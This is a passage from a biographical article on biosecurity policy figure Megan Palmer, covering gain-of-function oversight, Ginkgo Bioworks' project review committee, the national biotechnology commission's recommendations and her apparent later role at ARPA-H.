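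In May 2024 the White House replaced the two frameworks with a single policy. It applied to research funded by any federal agency and covered more agents than before, which met some of the paper's demands. It is hard to tell how much the paper contributed, because the NSABB had made its own recommendations and staff at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had already sent proposals to the board and the White House, according to the center's *Center faculty contribute to commentary published in Science*. The new policy was to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research," which makes pathogens more transmissible or harmful, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. A general suspension went further than the paper, which called for reviewers to judge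 each project on its merits.

### Access for everyone, with security built in

Palmer wanted strict review of a small class of experiments but very wide access to biotechnology in general. In a 2021 interview with Vieira, *We must build a world where everyone, everywhere, can build with biology*, she argued that people everywhere have problems, from disease to pollution, that biology could help them solve, and that they should have the tools to solve them. She preferred many local producers to a few central factories.

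She and Endy developed the same idea after the September 2022 White House summit on the bioeconomy, the part of the economy that makes goods and services with biology. Palmer attended the summit, which launched a federal biotechnology initiative alongside $2 billion of investment. In *At White House Summit on Bioeconomy*, a joint interview published by FSI, CISAC's parent institute, the two called biology "democracy's natural ally." They welcomed plans to count biotechnology properly in economic statistics and hoped for standard units for measuring gene activity. They suggested that a local brewery might one day use engineered yeast to make a medicine that would otherwise come from across the world. They wanted safety and security to be part of all federal work on the bioeconomy, but did not mention that drug traffickers could also seek to use such yeast.

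Pathogens raise a more serious worry. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* points out that scientists have built polio, the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch. The genetic sequences are public, and wider access to biotechnology may let reckless or malicious people do similar work. Fukuyama, Palmer's co-author in 2015, had said in Lab Manager's *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research* that dangerous biology, unlike nuclear weapons, "doesn't take large-scale labs."

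Palmer told Vieira that this was "a key challenge." She pointed out that natural diseases already make the world unsafe, and that people with biological tools can help defend against them. Because biology is everywhere, she said, "you ultimately can't lock up the tools." She relied instead on the international treaty against biological weapons, a culture in which users watch for danger, and systems that detect and respond to trouble quickly. She acknowledged that the treaty was not enough.

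This is a good answer to accidents and careless work, since most people who use biotechnology want to avoid harm and can learn how. It is weaker against people who intend harm, because they can ignore the culture, and defenders may need months to produce a vaccine against an agent that takes far less time to release. Some controls are still useful, even though it is impossible to lock up every tool. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers order, and Evans and colleagues cited an industry group that already does so. Palmer did accept some limits. She told Vieira that there were "territories that we do not want to stray into," and the 2022 paper proposed that reviewers consider the risks of releasing the genome sequences of enhanced pandemic pathogens and computational methods for designing them. But such a review depends on researchers submitting their plans, which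 someone working in secret would not do.

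## Ginkgo Bioworks, the national biotechnology commission and ARPA-H, from 2023

In early 2023 Palmer left Bio.Polis to become Senior Director of Public Impact at Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers organisms for customers. She started in February, according to The Org, a website that publishes company organization charts. Ginkgo's sustainability report, *Caring at Ginkgo* (2023), places her hiring in the first quarter of that year.

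### Reviewing customers' projects at Ginkgo

Ginkgo does genetic engineering for other companies, such as a drug maker that needs a new enzyme or a fertilizer company that wants microbes to supply crops with nitrogen. Its automated laboratory, the Foundry, builds and tests large numbers of genetic designs. Its Codebase holds DNA sequences, microbial strains and knowledge from earlier projects, which the company reuses for new customers. Ginkgo counted more than 100 cell-engineering projects in 2022. It also ran a biosecurity business, which began with COVID-19 tests for schools and communities and later looked for new variants among air travelers arriving in the United States.

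Ginkgo sells its services so widely that it has limited control over what people do with the results. It promised customers that it would not "pick winners" among their products, but it also argued that technology is not neutral and that the company should care how people use its platform. In July 2022, several months before Palmer arrived, employees elected nine colleagues to a Caring Committee, which had to reconcile these two positions case by case.

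The committee's questions became part of the planning document that Ginkgo prepares when it launches a project, alongside cost and risk. Project leaders have to consider how the work might make the world better, who might lose out if it succeeds, and what unintended consequences could follow. For example, one of Ginkgo's partners made a key ingredient by fermentation instead of extracting it from plants, and cut its carbon, land and water footprint by more than 99% on average. The benefit of such a project is obvious, but the committee would also consider whether farmers who grow the plant might lose out. It could then look for outside advisers, ask Ginkgo's lawyers to add restrictions to the contract, suggest a different research approach to the customer, or recommend that Ginkgo not pursue the project for now.

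For every project, the committee considered whether the work protected genetic privacy, and it had to make sure that nobody used the platform for applications with "only offensive weapons uses." Most dual-use research would pass that test because it also has a peaceful purpose, so the committee had to judge such projects case by case.

Ginkgo turned its general commitment into a definite rule most clearly in its disease surveillance abroad. In 2022 it signed memoranda of understanding on biosecurity in Qatar, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Botswana and elsewhere. A government with a poor human rights record could misuse information about who is infected, so Ginkgo set up its international projects to collect data anonymously and in aggregate.

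By the end of March 2023 the committee had reviewed more than 100 projects, or about 11 a month. Ginkgo did not say how many the committee had changed or stopped, so it is impossible to tell whether the reviews made much difference. Palmer had complained for years that few organizations measured whether their safety rules worked. The committee could only make recommendations, and its members worked for a company that depended on winning projects. Ginkgo gave employees shares with ten votes each and argued that owners would take a longer view of the company's effects, though owners also profit when the company accepts more work.

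Palmer's part in this is hard to separate from the committee's. Ginkgo described her as a "key hire" who would help direct the platform toward the greatest benefit and raise standards across the industry. According to an undated World Economic Forum biography, she led the work of turning the company's commitment into "an operational strategy." The elected committee and its questions predated her, so she more likely developed the procedure than invented it. When Ginkgo published its report, the committee was working on ways to raise concerns earlier in negotiations with customers and to let all employees suggest improvements. No public source ties Palmer to a particular project decision, but she signed the report's foreword with Ryan Morhard, one of her first LEAP fellows and by then a senior director at Ginkgo.

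### Staff designee to the commission's chair

From July 2023, according to The Org, Palmer was also staff designee to the chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Congress created the temporary commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. The commission's *About the Commissioners* describes 11 members, including four sitting members of Congress, with the rest from industry, universities, defense and intelligence. Their job was to review how new biotechnology affects national security and to advise Congress on keeping the United States ahead. Neither The Org nor the World Economic Forum explains what Palmer's position involved.

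When she began, the chair was Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's co-founder and chief executive, whose selection appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections*. Palmer was therefore staff designee to the head of her own employer. Like her, Kelly has a doctorate in biological engineering from MIT.

Ginkgo maintained that Kelly served on the commission in his personal capacity. When he testified to the House select committee on China in March 2024, Kelly said he was speaking as Ginkgo's chief executive and not as the commission's chair, and then presented the Foundry as "essential infrastructure" for a competitive bioeconomy (Kelly, 2024).

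Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, replaced Kelly as chair on September 12, 2024. Kelly said he was returning to "focusing all of my attention on Ginkgo." In its announcement, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024) thanked him for his leadership and did not mention any conflict of interest. The chairmen of the House and Senate armed services committees called companies like Ginkgo "integral" to the government's work on biotechnology.

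It is unclear how long Palmer stayed. The World Economic Forum's biography lists her Ginkgo job as past and her commission role as current, which would mean she went on to serve under Young. But people often update such biographies only in part, and no dated source confirms that she served under him.

### What the commission recommended

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* in April 2025. The commission had finished the report in 2024, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025), so much of the work dates from Kelly's time as chair. No source attributes any of the report's recommendations to Palmer.

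The report is mainly about competition with China. The commissioners warned that the United States had about three years to act before it fell behind, perhaps for good. They asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, create a national coordination office in the White House, and bar companies that work with US security agencies or the health department from using certain Chinese suppliers.

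The commissioners treated AI mainly as a tool that makes biology faster. Their main example was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the shapes of hundreds of millions of proteins. Work that once took months or years could now take a weekend. Such systems learn from large collections of biological measurements, and the commissioners wanted the Department of Energy to build a "Web of Biological Data" that would give researchers a single point of access to high-quality data. They also wanted to keep China from obtaining sensitive American data in bulk.

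On biosecurity, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology asked Congress to direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" research. The commission criticized existing oversight in *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, writing that researchers have to struggle through unwieldy bureaucratic processes. It also wanted earlier detection of a wide range of biological threats, and biosecurity training every two to three years for relevant federal staff. It proposed a separate training program for federal employees on the uses of AI in biotechnology and ways to reduce biological risks, and a permanent, independent body to advise Congress on the ethics of new technology.

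The commission's priorities overlap only partly with Palmer's. In 2022 she and her co-authors asked for many more reviews of pathogen research, while the commission wanted to exempt familiar biotechnology products from unnecessary regulation. These aims are compatible, since an engineered crop and an enhanced influenza virus can be regulated differently. She and the commission differ more over access. Palmer said in 2021 that everyone, everywhere, should be able to build with biology. The commissioners wrote that "China does not have a right to American research," although they also favored working with other countries, including China "where prudent," on safety and security standards. Palmer does not appear to have commented publicly on this difference.

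Sam Weiss Evans, Palmer's colleague from LEAP and the 2020 paper, worked for the commission and represented it in a Capitol Hill discussion with Young about biosecurity and AI. According to *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account, one weakness the speakers identified was that no single authority coordinates biosafety and biosecurity across the federal government. Palmer, Fukuyama and Relman had criticized the same problem in 2015.

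### Advisory roles and the question of AI

While at Ginkgo, Palmer co-chaired the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Synthetic Biology. In 2023, Ginkgo cited this as one of the ways it took part in debates about field-wide standards. The Org also lists her as a synthetic biology expert for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and as a member of a biotechnology and biosecurity task force at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. She sat on the board of Revive & Restore, which applies biotechnology to wildlife conservation.

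She joined another task force at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's page *Dr. Megan Palmer* lists two online events she took part in. One, which also included Kelly, was on biotechnology and American competitiveness, and the other was on the state of the US bioeconomy.

Palmer has said very little in public about AI and biology, at least under her own name. Her profile at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI dates from her years at CISAC and does not mention any work on AI. It describes her work on dual-use research, the spread of safety practices between countries, and the security effects of design choices. Her closest statement on the subject is probably the 2022 paper's proposal on computational methods for designing pathogens, which would cover some uses of AI, though the paper was about pathogen research in general.

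### ARPA-H and the outdated biographies

In May 2025, the speaker list for SynBioBeta, an industry conference in San Jose, still gave Palmer's title as Senior Director of Public Impact at Ginkgo. By the 2026 summit at Stanford, the Hoover Institution was introducing her as Lead for Responsible Innovation at ARPA-H. She probably changed jobs between the two events, though neither she nor the agency seems to have announced a start date. Endy and Kuldell, who had helped bring her into synthetic biology, also spoke at the summit.

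ARPA-H has not published a description of her duties either. Its *Our People* page did not list her in May 2026, but the page covers senior officials, program managers and portfolio leads, and her post may not be in any of those groups. Her absence is therefore weak evidence against the Hoover listing.

Such a post could contribute to a procedure the agency already had. ARPA-H asks how each of its programs might be "misperceived or misused" and how to prevent that, according to *Preventing the Misuse of Breakthrough Health Research*, a set of recommendations to the agency from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. If a program aimed to build a better system for delivering genes into human cells, its managers would have to consider whether someone could use it to deliver a harmful gene. The question resembles Ginkgo's about unintended consequences, but a funder is in a stronger position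 than a contractor because it can build precautions into a program before any laboratory receives money. It is not public whether Palmer works on these reviews.

Older biographies still cause confusion about her position. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls her executive director of Bio.Polis. FSI gives her Ginkgo title at the top of its page and her Bio.Polis title in the text below. The World Economic Forum has two conflicting biographies. The older one has her Stanford title in the heading and describes the Ginkgo job as current, while the newer one describes it as past. The Org lists the Ginkgo and Bio.Polis posts together as if she held both, although CISAC already called her the former director of Bio.Polis in early 2023.

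It is unclear whether she is still an adjunct professor at Stanford. The most recent dated evidence that she held the position is a SynBioBeta listing from May 2025. The World Economic Forum's newer biography lists it among her earlier roles and mentions only her CISAC affiliation as a current Stanford tie, while the Hoover page gives no Stanford title at all. She may have given up the professorship when she joined ARPA-H.
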